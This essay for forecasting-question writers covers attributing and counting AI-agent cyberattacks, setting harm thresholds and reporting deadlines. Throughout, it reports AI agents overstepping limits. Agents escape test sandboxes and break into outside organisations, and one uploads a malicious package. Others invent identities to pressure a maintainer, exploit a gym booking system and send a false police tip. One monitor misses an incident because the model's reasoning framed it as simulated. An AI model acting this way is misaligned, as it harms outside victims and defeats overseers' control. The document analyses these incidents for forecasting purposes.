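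Agents can also learn to avoid traps. In another study that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an agent recognised 19% of open-source honeypots without help and 97% after its instructions included clues to look for. An attack on a decoy has no real victim, so the question writer has to specify whether it counts.

### Who was behind the attack

Knowing which AI carried out an attack rarely reveals who ran it, because many people use the same models and agent programs. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents, including JADEPUFFER and the attack on Taiwan, under one label. Its title mentions three actors, but a hurried resolver might take "cluster" to mean one group.

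Security firms and governments usually grade their attributions in words. "Almost certain" normally describes how likely a claim is to be true, while "moderate confidence" describes how good the evidence is. If a question accepts only "high confidence" and an agency writes "almost certain", the resolver won't know whether that counts. The writer should state the weakest wording that counts and allow equivalents.

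The question writer should also specify which claim the confidence level applies to. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) found 102 reported cases in which people used generative AI to interfere with or influence elections in 2023 and 2024. It considered it "almost certain" that Russia, China and others use such tools to spread disinformation, but it could not attribute most of the campaigns to specific actors. An agency can be sure that a country runs such campaigns without knowing who was responsible for a particular one. Tenable mentions a "Chinese-speaking operator assessed by Unit 42 with moderate confidence", where the confidence could apply to the operator's language, their identity or both.

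Firms and governments may disagree because each sees different machines, or because some infer more than others from the same evidence. The Russian comments in exploit_agent's code, for example, suggest that somebody involved spoke Russian. Concluding that the attackers were in Russia requires more evidence, since many people elsewhere speak the language, and blaming the Russian state requires still more. A model could also have written the comments, in whatever language its user preferred or wanted investigators to see. Google said only "Russian-speaking", but the headline of Stevenson (2026), *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, dropped the word "speaking".

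Governments and companies may stay silent about who was responsible for several reasons. A government may know from intercepted messages and not want to reveal that it can read them. A company may fear a lawsuit, or may not know who did it. A resolver can't tell which reason applies, so silence shouldn't count as evidence that an attribution is wrong.

Attribution times vary widely. OpenAI identified itself as the operator five days after Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown operator. Outside investigators are unlikely to work that fast or to have evidence as good as the operator's. Anthropic took about two months to publicly blame a state-sponsored group for the espionage campaign. The first reports on JADEPUFFER, the Taiwan attack and exploit_agent named nobody.

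A question that requires a named operator is more likely to count an accident at an AI company than a crime, regardless of which is more common, because criminals rarely identify themselves. The people behind exploit_agent have much more reason to stay quiet than OpenAI, which had good reasons to disclose its accident.

### "Widely attributed to an AI"

Three Metaculus questions from May 2023 made attribution part of the event being forecast. Each asked whether an attack would be "widely attributed" to an AI, or to an AI cyberattack, before 2025.

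| Question | Event | Forecasters | Final forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17177 | Major attack on voting systems in a G20 country | 75 | 0.1% | No |
| 17178 | Theft of more than $10 million of intellectual property | 66 | 1% | No |
| 17179 | Infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country | 84 | 1% | No |

The first two are Metaculus' *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (2023) and *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property* (2023), whose full titles continue with the wording about attribution and the deadline. dschwarz and will_aldred wrote the third.

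If a question uses the phrase "widely attributed", the resolver has to measure agreement, which can be broad even when the evidence comes from one source. After Google published its report on exploit_agent, Otto, Stevenson and The Jerusalem Post all covered the claim, and The Jerusalem Post also quoted *Politico*. A resolver could count four outlets and call that wide attribution, although all the evidence came from Google. The question could also wrongly resolve No if a provider published convincing logs of a theft that few journalists covered.

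The result can even depend on whether a headline presents people or an AI as the attacker. In Otto's headline, Russian-speaking hackers run the attack, while in Stevenson's, "AI bots" carry it out. Question 17177 asked about attribution "to an AI", so under a literal reading only Stevenson's headline would support a Yes. The other two questions asked about "an AI cyberattack", which fits both headlines.

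The background texts used different words again. According to the text that Manifold copied for its version of 17179, no infrastructure attack had yet been "directly attributed" to AI systems, where Manifold's *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* has "directly attributable". An attack can be attributable to an AI before anyone has attributed it, because "attributable" requires only that the evidence support that conclusion. Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property* is narrower. It mentions AI systems "that probe for weaknesses", which would leave out a thief who used AI only to write a phishing email. The descriptions on these copies consist of a link to Metaculus and the background, so a trader who didn't follow the link had only the title to go by.

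As far as the results show, these differences didn't matter, because all three questions were about very large events and resolved No. For a similar question about smaller attacks in 2026, the resolver would have had to decide how many sources make an attribution "wide", and whether two articles about one report count as two sources.

### One body, two bodies or published evidence

A writer can replace "widely attributed" with a requirement that a resolver can check. Manifold's question about restricted high-risk systems requires a report from a government or international body, and counts news coverage only if it clearly relays such a body's findings. The resolver doesn't have to count headlines, but the rule excludes any case that only a security firm has investigated, however good the firm's evidence.

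Each of the usual rules has its own typical errors.

| Rule | How it can produce a false Yes | How it can produce a false No |
|---|---|---|
| One named body must confirm the attribution | The body is wrong, or readers take a relayed claim for a finding, as they could with the Spanish agency's announcement | The body stays silent, as Taiwan's digital ministry did, or never sees the evidence |
| Two independent bodies must agree | The second relies on the first, as Expel and WatchGuard mainly relied on Sysdig | Only one body has the evidence, as seems to be true of exploit_agent |
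| Somebody must publish technical evidence | The evidence shows that a model wrote the code, but a person ran it | The investigators keep the details private, as Anthropic largely did |

The second rule reduces false confirmations, but it may also exclude more true claims than writers expect. Suppose a body wrongly confirms 10% of false claims and publicly confirms 40% of true ones. If two bodies work independently, both will confirm only 1% of the false claims and 16% of the true ones. If the second body merely repeats the first, false confirmations stay at 10% and the extra requirement achieves nothing. "Independent" therefore has to mean that each body examined its own evidence, not just that it has a separate name and website.

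For the first kind of attribution, one source that has examined the evidence and describes it is usually the best compromise, because few attacks leave evidence in two places. A clause could read:

> A source that examined logs, commands or files from the attack states that an AI agent, not a person or a fixed script, carried out the actions that gained entry, and describes the evidence. The source need not identify the model or the operator.

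If the question also asks who was responsible, the writer can add:

> A source states, with at least moderate confidence or in equivalent words, that the named person, group or state was behind this attack. Evidence of the operator's language is not enough on its own.

Hugging Face's disclosure would have satisfied the first clause before anyone outside OpenAI could have satisfied the second. Google's report on exploit_agent should satisfy the first clause, but it does not satisfy the second for any named group or state. In the campaign Deepwatch describes, the agent stalled at the login and a person carried out the confirmed break-ins, so the words "gained entry" exclude that campaign unless the agent got into some other system by itself.

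## Choosing whose report counts

Even a good standard of evidence helps only if someone who has the evidence publishes it. A question about whether an AI attack will be "reported" or "confirmed" therefore depends on both an event and its disclosure, as the market on North Korea's missile launch did.

### From an attack to a usable report

A resolver can answer Yes only if an attack happens, somebody notices it, somebody publishes an account, and the account makes clear what people did. The chances below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

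| Step | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| An attack occurs before the deadline | 0.9 | 90% |
| Somebody detects it | 0.7 | 63% |
| Somebody publishes an account | 0.6 | 38% |
| The account describes the human role clearly | 0.5 | 19% |

A forecaster who is 90% sure that an attack will happen should give this question a probability of only 19%. Becoming certain of the attack would raise the forecast to 21%, while increasing the chance of publication from 60% to 90% would raise it to 28%. In this example, forecasters would do better to study companies' disclosure policies than hackers' abilities.

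Missing reports matter less for a yes-or-no question once attacks are common. If ten attacks occur and each has a 21% chance of producing a usable report, the chance of at least one such report is about 91%, provided the chances are independent. But a question about the number of attacks would resolve at about two instead of ten. If the chance that a company publishes then rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the count would grow by half even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

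The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a company's policy affects every incident it knows about, and its disclosure can lead another company to search its own records.

### What each source can see

| Source | What it can see | Why it might exaggerate | Why it might stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Instructions and actions, if the model ran on their systems | To make a model look powerful or their monitoring look good | Lawsuits, new rules, embarrassment |
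| Victims | Traces on their own machines, and what is missing | A new kind of attacker is a better excuse than a weak password | Worried customers; often they haven't noticed |
| Security firms | Clients' machines, decoys, files that attackers leave exposed | They sell protection | Promises to clients; a wish to keep watching the attacker |
| Governments | Intelligence, confidential reports, documents they can demand | To support a law or blame a rival | Secret methods, unfinished investigations |
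| Courts | What the parties submit | Each party argues its own side | Sealed documents, settlements before trial |
| The press | What others publish, say or leak | "First" attracts readers | No source, or a case too small to cover |

A government agency's report can also be a self-report. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described what AI agents had done during hacking tests. The Institute for Security and Technology considered this the most comprehensive of that summer's disclosures, but AISI had run the tests itself and had deliberately given the agents internet access.

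Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was published on 23 October, eleven weeks after AISI's report. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The Institute for Security and Technology counts actions rather than runs, and attributes 15 of the 17 actions to that model. Neither figure is a count of intrusions. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

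Some official statements come from offices that have not investigated the facts. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing the model internally and had not yet released it. A resolver who accepted any government statement might conclude that the model was already on sale.

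News reports sometimes cover incidents that no company or agency would announce. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) called one such incident "Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack". An employee of an Australian AI company had asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another person from a waitlist. Nobody had asked it to do that, so the label is defensible, but few forecasters would guess from the label alone that the incident involved gym bookings.

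### What Anthropic found when it looked

The number of known incidents in 2026 depended heavily on who searched for them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs where Claude could have reached the internet, it broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

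In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, it uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

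The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. If a question had accepted only victims' reports, these incidents would probably never have counted. Anthropic might have found them later, or not at all, if OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face.

Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The company's July search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that Anthropic had asked METR to conduct.

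Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the July search, but it still depends on an AI's reading of what AI models wrote. In separate tests, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the incident with the software package, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

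The September account would change the answers to several plausible questions.

| Question | Answer from the July account | Answer from the September account |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents had Anthropic found? | Three | Four |
| When was the earliest? | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Did Claude destroy any data? | Not mentioned | Yes, it deleted records in one incident |
| Was the model misaligned, or was it mainly a faulty test? | Closer to a faulty test | Misaligned |

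The last row is relevant to the Manifold list of incident types, which includes a cybersecurity incident attributable to an agent's misaligned behaviour. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims". Waiting six weeks for the September account would have moved a resolver from leaning No to leaning Yes.

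### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

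Running commands on somebody's server through a flaw could well count as an intrusion, but this doesn't contradict the September search, because Anthropic was looking for incidents at least as severe as the first four. The answer to a question that counted "intrusions Anthropic discloses" would therefore depend partly on the company's own severity threshold. Outsiders can't easily apply a different one, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems.

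One of the affected organisations is known. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

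This wasn't an intrusion, since the form was meant for public use. It is still useful to a question writer because the date of each step is known. Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, for a full delay of 81 days. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

The case also shows a problem with requiring two sources. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported a police statement announcing the tip before Anthropic had released its own account. The police knew about the AI only because Anthropic had told them, so their statement didn't independently confirm its involvement, though it can look as if it did. From their own records, the police could confirm that the tip had arrived and gone to spam, but apparently not who or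 what had written it.

### Questions that one company can decide

Metaculus question 45467 asks whether it will be "confirmed" before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took any of OpenAI's model weights. Its title doesn't specify who must confirm it. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because the weights would have left its network and it has the records. Someone else could find a copy of the weights, or an outside investigator could publish evidence of the theft. But investigators would probably need OpenAI's records, and METR agreed to answer only a specific set of questions about the incident.

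If nobody confirms a theft before the deadline, the question resolves No by default, even if the agents took the weights and OpenAI never denied it.

This makes the forecast hard to interpret. If t is the chance that the agents took weights and c is the chance of confirmation in time if they did, the chance of a Yes is

t × c

assuming that nobody confirms a theft that didn't happen. Metaculus forecasters gave the question 7%. If they thought that confirmation of a real theft was as likely as not, their figure implies a 14% chance of theft. If they thought c was only 10%, it implies 70%. A policymaker would react very differently to these two numbers, and the question can't distinguish them.

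Another question about stolen weights, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, explicitly depends on disclosure. It resolves Yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic itself discloses a cyberattack and believes that somebody stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. The market probability was 41% in May 2026. One trading bot put the chance at about 25%, reasoning that a thief would have to succeed, take weights rather than other data, and steal them from a company that would then announce the theft. The bot added that companies have every incentive to play down such breaches.

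The wording at least warns forecasters that the question resolves No if the company says nothing, but it allows no other source to replace the company. If a government published proof of a theft and the company stayed silent, the answer would still be No. Even a careful reader can miss this. Another bot, which claimed to have worked from the "explicit criteria", wrote that it would change its forecast if a disclosure linked a state to a particular theft. Such a disclosure would count only if it came from one of the four companies.

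A writer asking whether thefts will occur should accept reports from any source that has examined the evidence. To learn how readily AI companies disclose thefts, the writer can ask whether a company will announce one, preferably alongside a separate question about the thefts themselves. Comparing the two forecasts would give a rough idea of how often forecasters expect thefts to go unannounced.

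### What the law requires companies to report

Laws that require companies to report incidents only partly solve this problem, because most cover only severe harm and the reports usually go to an official rather than the public.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | No, it goes to the EU's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities |
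| California's frontier AI law | A critical safety incident, broadly one that kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery | No, it goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | No, it goes to the state |
| US securities rule adopted in 2023, for listed companies | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Yes |
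| US critical infrastructure reporting law of 2022 | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours, once the final rule applies | No, it goes to the federal cybersecurity agency |

Start dates and definitions can change after a law passes and before it is enforced, so a writer who relies on one of these duties should check its status on the day the question opens. Under the 2022 law, for example, companies don't have to report anything until the agency issues a final rule.

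California's law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because nobody died or was injured and the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. The US securities rule does not apply to privately held companies. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers had not disclosed any similar failures by then, but warned that this did not mean they had had none. A Meta model's break-in during a security test has since become public.

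Data protection rules may catch smaller cases, because they cover the exposure of personal data however it happened. The Spanish breach became public after the affected organisation notified the data protection agency. But a company can file a notification without knowing whether the intruder was a person or an AI.

These deadlines do little about slow detection. California's 15 days, for instance, begin only when a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic published its account of the July findings six days after identifying the three incidents, which would have met a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one. But the earliest of these dated from April, and the company did not find another, from January, until August.

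The words "reported to a regulator" are a poor choice for a forecasting question because a company could file a report that nobody outside the agency sees, and the resolver would then wrongly answer No. Requiring a public statement is safer, although some incidents known to officials won't count.

### What California's suit has put on record

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Companies rarely disclose how many times agents have escaped their control in tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 such incidents but had made only 27 public.

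If both figures count the same kind of incident, the chance that OpenAI had published an incident it knew about was at most 0.34, well below the invented 0.6 in the chain above. The figures cover only one company and come from its opponent in a lawsuit, who has an interest in making the gap look large.

Reports also differ on what the 80 incidents were. The summary line of *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reads as if agents had escaped more than 80 times and launched cyberattacks. Xinhua describes only a loss of control, and an agent can leave its test environment without entering anyone else's system. A resolver who read the summary line quickly could record 80 intrusions.

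Other parts of the state's case are about blame. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" testing models without adequate safeguards in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that Bonta's office considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A court may have to decide both points, but neither would help a resolver count the intrusions.

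The suit may still become a valuable source, because lawyers can demand documents that OpenAI would not publish voluntarily. Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and filed the complaint less than seven weeks later. A trial would take much longer, and the parties might settle first, so a question that depends on a court's findings needs a distant resolution date.

A rule on sources could read:

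> The resolver may rely on a public statement by the provider or the victim, a finding by a government agency or court, or a published investigation by anyone who examined evidence from the incident. A public statement by the operator counts only if the operator also publishes logs or lets an outside investigator examine them. A news report counts only for what it attributes to one of these sources. A claim in a lawsuit does not count until a court accepts it or the company concerned publicly admits it. If a source revises its account before the resolution date, the latest version applies.

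Under this rule, there are four Anthropic incidents rather than three, and California's figure of 80 doesn't count until OpenAI repeats it publicly. The condition on operators means that a hacker's boast can't resolve a question. It would also exclude the gym booking if the user's word were the only evidence.

### Counting entries in incident databases

If a question takes its yearly count from a public database, the database's editors or software make all these judgements instead of the resolver, using rules that suit a different purpose.

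The OECD's monitor has three July entries for the Hugging Face affair, while the AI Incident Database, a separate public archive, has one. That entry, *Incident 1604*, combines 12 reports, three of them from OpenAI or Hugging Face, and includes the attack on the Modal Labs customer. A resolver who mistakenly counted reports instead of incidents would get 12.

The archive's grouping policy could also hide an increase. If a new case has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the editors list it as a "variant" under the first incident. If OpenAI's agents had broken into ten more companies in the same way, the number of entries might not have changed. Another entry covers 53 instances in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. The AI Incident Database also has an entry for an early Claude Mythos model that escaped from a closed test environment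 after a researcher challenged it to break out. Of these three entries, only incident 1604 clearly involves a break-in at an outside organisation.

The details within an entry need checking too. According to the OECD monitor's AI-generated description of the Hugging Face intrusion, no customer data was stolen, but Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both could be true if the agents looked at the data without copying it, but a resolver would need to know whether they copied it. The monitor also classifies the intrusion as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Few people would consider a site for sharing AI models critical infrastructure, but a question that counted entries in this category would include the intrusion.

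A resolver shouldn't describe such an entry as a finding by the OECD, either, since its contents, according to the monitor, do not represent the organisation's official views. The other database lists Hugging Face's production infrastructure among the AI systems implicated in the incident, although it was the agents' target. An editor inferred the database's date for the incident, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account.

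Both databases can help a resolver find cases they might otherwise miss. The resolver can then open the original sources, remove duplicates and apply the question's definition to each case. If the question counts database entries instead, it should at least specify the database, the date of the copy to use, and whether to count by event date or entry date. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, would count in January by event date but in September at the earliest by entry date.

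## Setting harm thresholds, deadlines and the form of the answer

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about attacks on critical infrastructure required the use of AI, a link to a state, and disruption. It resolved No, but that result doesn't show which condition failed. The AI condition was loosely worded, so it was easy to meet. The state condition was not very hard to meet either, because a group with only suspected ties to a state qualified if it was on an established list of such groups. The disruption condition was much stricter, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported would not have met it.

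The attacks on Swiss infrastructure operators and Taiwanese energy companies would not have counted even with a later deadline, because neither Switzerland nor Taiwan is on the question's list of countries.

### How joined conditions hide the reason for a No

Requiring several conditions to be met lowers the probability that a question resolves yes, because the chances multiply. Two forecasters could both have given the RAND question 4% (an invented figure) on the day it opened, for opposite reasons.

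| Chance that, before the deadline, ... | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| at least one cyberattack disrupts infrastructure in a listed country | 95% | 95% |
| if so, somebody links at least one of those attacks to a state | 30% | 6% |
| if so, a credible report calls at least one of the state-linked attacks AI-assisted | 14% | 70% |
| all three happen | 4% | 4% |

The first forecaster expects states to disrupt infrastructure, but rarely with AI. The second thinks states probably won't disrupt it, but that reporters will mention AI if they do. A government deciding how to prepare would want to know which forecaster is right, but an answer of No is consistent with both views.

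The crowd's actual 4% is even harder to interpret because it is the last figure computed before the question closed, when hardly any time was left for a new attack. It mostly reflected the chance that an earlier attack had already met the criteria, and perhaps a few outdated forecasts.

The disruption clauses conflict over money as well as data theft. Losses above $1 million count as a qualifying disruption, but breaches that disrupt nothing are excluded. If thieves copy a hospital's records without interrupting care, and the hospital spends $2 million on lawyers and letters to patients, both clauses apply. RAND could have settled this by adding a sentence that gives the exclusions priority, or by dropping financial losses from the list and measuring only hours of lost service.

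### How much harm is enough

There are good reasons to include harm in a question. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that policymakers should judge cybersecurity by its real-world effects, such as financial losses and interrupted services, more than by technical counts such as the number of flaws found. A harm threshold also stops a trivial incident, such as the gym booking, from deciding the answer.

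A threshold can be lower than it sounds if a question offers several ways to meet it. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some...* (2023) required any one of a death, $10 million of damage, or an institution unable to function, and the third was probably the easiest to meet. According to the criteria on Manifold's copy, a facility only had to be unable to continue basic functions "at any given point", so a clinic that closed for an afternoon might have qualified. The same sentence includes a minimum market value of $100 million, but it isn't clear whether this applies only to companies or also to medical and government facilities.

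The 132 forecasters on that question ended at 0.4%. A second Metaculus question had the same title but a deadline three months earlier, and its 32 forecasters, some of whom may have been bots, gave it 35%. The timing of the forecasts probably explains much of the gap, because the 0.4% dates from the very end of the period. The deadlines can't explain it, since an attack in time for September would also have been in time for December. A lower threshold made a large difference to traders on Manifold, who at one point gave a 68% chance to $1 million of damage from phishing with a language model's help and 30% to the major cyberattack.

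Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over $100 million...* has a single threshold and requires the damage to be "quantifiable and directly attributable" to the AI's uncontrolled behaviour. Traders gave it a 25% chance. The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of incident the question covers, but the company disclosed what the agents had reached, not a financial loss. The intrusion can't meet the threshold unless someone estimates the damage in dollars.

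The same question counts "economic harm from market disruptions", and its background mentions a chatbot's mistake that erased $100 billion of shareholder value. If falls in share prices count, a company worth $1 trillion would reach the $100 million threshold with a fall of only 0.01%. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* avoids this by generally excluding stock market swings.

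Manifold's question about serious damage to a major company does use share prices. The damage must exceed $1 billion, bankrupt the company, or cut its market value to at least 50% below its lowest point earlier in 2026. If a company was worth $10 billion at its low in January and $20 billion in June, and an agent's mistake then cut it to $6 billion, it wouldn't qualify on market value. It would have lost 70% of its value but be only 40% below the January low.

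A harm threshold also needs a rule about cause. Manifold's $1 billion question counts an AI-led cyberattack only if the attack would have been impossible without AI. JADEPUFFER would probably fail this test however much damage it did, since a person with the same administrator password could have encrypted the same database. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* requires only that the AI was the "primary cause", with legal or moral fault as a suggested guide. That guide works for a collapsed bridge that an AI designed, but not well for a crime, because the criminal would be legally at fault.

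Thresholds stated in words are even harder to apply. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have* (2023), question 16860, is about the first report of "significant real-world harm". Its 43 forecasters put half their probability between 30 November 2023 and 13 January 2025, and only 4.3% after the end of 2026. The question may have gone unresolved for so long because no such harm had been reported, or because nobody had decided whether any reported harm was "significant".

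### Deaths and dollars in the same threshold

Question writers often set a threshold that either deaths or financial damage can meet, which treats a certain number of deaths as equivalent to a certain amount of money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey question about an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Metaculus has two questions about AI malfunctions before 2032, one with much higher thresholds than the other.

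| Question | Damage | Deaths | Damage per death | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, cyberattack using language models before 2025 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | 0.4% at the close |
| Manifold, AI incident by the end of 2026 | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million | 34% |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction before 2032 | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million | 80% |
| Metaculus, larger AI malfunction before 2032 | $200 billion | 1,000 | $200 million | 40% |
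| Forecasting Research Institute, AI-driven event by the end of 2050 | $100 billion | 50 | $2 billion | 62% (median expert) |

In the last row, the death toll will probably decide the answer. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 major cyber events since 1998, and none cost $100 billion. The most expensive was the SoBig worm of 2003, at about $73 billion in 2025 dollars. A cyberattack could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold by killing 50 people, but to meet it through economic damage, it would have to cost more than any event on that list. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 62% as a forecast of economic catastrophe.

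### Who puts a price on an attack

A threshold in dollars is useful only if somebody publishes a figure. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, writes that there are hardly any independent assessments of what cyber incidents cost. Victims and the firms that help them recover have the most data, but little reason to share it. Companies that do report costs define them differently.

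Insurers have some of the best records. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 70,000 American insurance claims, roughly 38,000 of which led to payouts. Half of the paid claims involved losses above $83,000, a tenth above $920,000, and one in forty above $5 million. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which draws on publicly reported incidents, gives a median loss of almost $3 million. The RAND question's $1 million threshold would exclude about nine in ten of the paid claims in Verizon's data but include more than half of the losses in Cyentia's.

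Averages complicate the comparison further, because a few huge claims can pull them up. A writer who wants a threshold that about half of attacks would pass needs a median. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK*, published by the British government's technology department (DSIT), puts the average cost of a significant attack on a business at almost £195,000. Verizon chose not to publish an average, but says that its own would be in the millions of dollars because of a few huge claims.

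Early loss figures are often too low. Verizon treats its numbers as minimums, since they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation, and 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open when it did the study. A resolver who has to decide within a week of an attack will rarely have a usable total.

Estimates for the largest events can differ by a factor of ten or more. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates for his 24 events, but ten of the events had only one estimate or several near-identical ones that may share a source. For the 2023 thefts through the file-transfer program MOVEit, estimates ran from $1 billion to $15.8 billion. The White House put the cost of the 2017 NotPetya malware at $10 billion, while two RAND researchers gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. An estimate of $8 billion came from an offhand remark Johansmeyer had made at an insurance workshop. Models of hypothetical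 attacks are no more precise. DIGIT reports that the consultancy KPMG put the cost of a three-day online banking outage at between £5.5 million and £231 million.

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit set up with insurers in mind, comes closest to a neutral source. It rates large incidents from 0 to 5 by their cost to the British economy and the number of people affected, and aims to do so within 30 days. According to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026), four to six people worked full time for over a month on the attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and a committee of five experts then reviewed the result. The centre plans an American version for 2027.

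Even these estimates are ranges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* (2026) reports £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion for Jaguar Land Rover, and £270 million to £440 million, with a median of £355 million, for the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. If a question about the retail attacks set a threshold of £400 million, it would resolve No using the median and Yes using the upper figure. The centre also treated the attacks on the two retailers as one event but left out an attack on Harrods from the same period. If a resolver had to judge each retailer separately, both might fall below the threshold.

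A question about lost service, such as a hospital turning away patients for 24 hours, is usually easier to resolve than one about dollar losses because outsiders can see the disruption. But it won't count thefts that interrupt nothing, so a writer who cares about those still needs a dollar threshold. The criteria should then specify whose estimate counts, that the resolver must use the central figure, and how the question resolves if nobody publishes an estimate.

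### The event, the report or both

A deadline can apply to the attack, to the report of it, or to both. The difference can be large, and we can calculate it with a simple formula.

Suppose qualifying attacks happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ a year. Divide a window of t years into n short intervals. The chance of an attack in any one of them is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without an attack is

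(1 − λt/n)ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt), so the chance of at least one attack is

1 − exp(−λt)

If attacks happen at an average rate of one a year, the chance of at least one in a six-month window is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. If every report appears three months after the attack and must also fall inside the window, only attacks in the first three months can count. The chance is then 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%.

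| Window | Only the attack must fall inside | Attack and report must both fall inside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 0% |
| 6 months | 39% | 22% |
| 1 year | 63% | 53% |
| 2 years | 86% | 83% |

Reporting delays matter most for short windows. Real delays also vary in length. If they average three months but follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones, the six-month figure is about 25% instead of 22%.

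If only the report has to fall inside the six-month window, the chance is again 39%, but it now covers attacks from three months before the question opens to three months before the deadline. Somebody may therefore already know of a qualifying attack when forecasting starts.

Assuming a constant rate is crude, because incidents cluster and the rate may rise as agents improve. If attacks still average one a year but always arrive in pairs, a pair comes only once every two years on average, and the chance of an attack within six months falls from 39% to 22%. A rising rate is easier to handle, because the forecaster can replace λt with the number of attacks they expect in the window.

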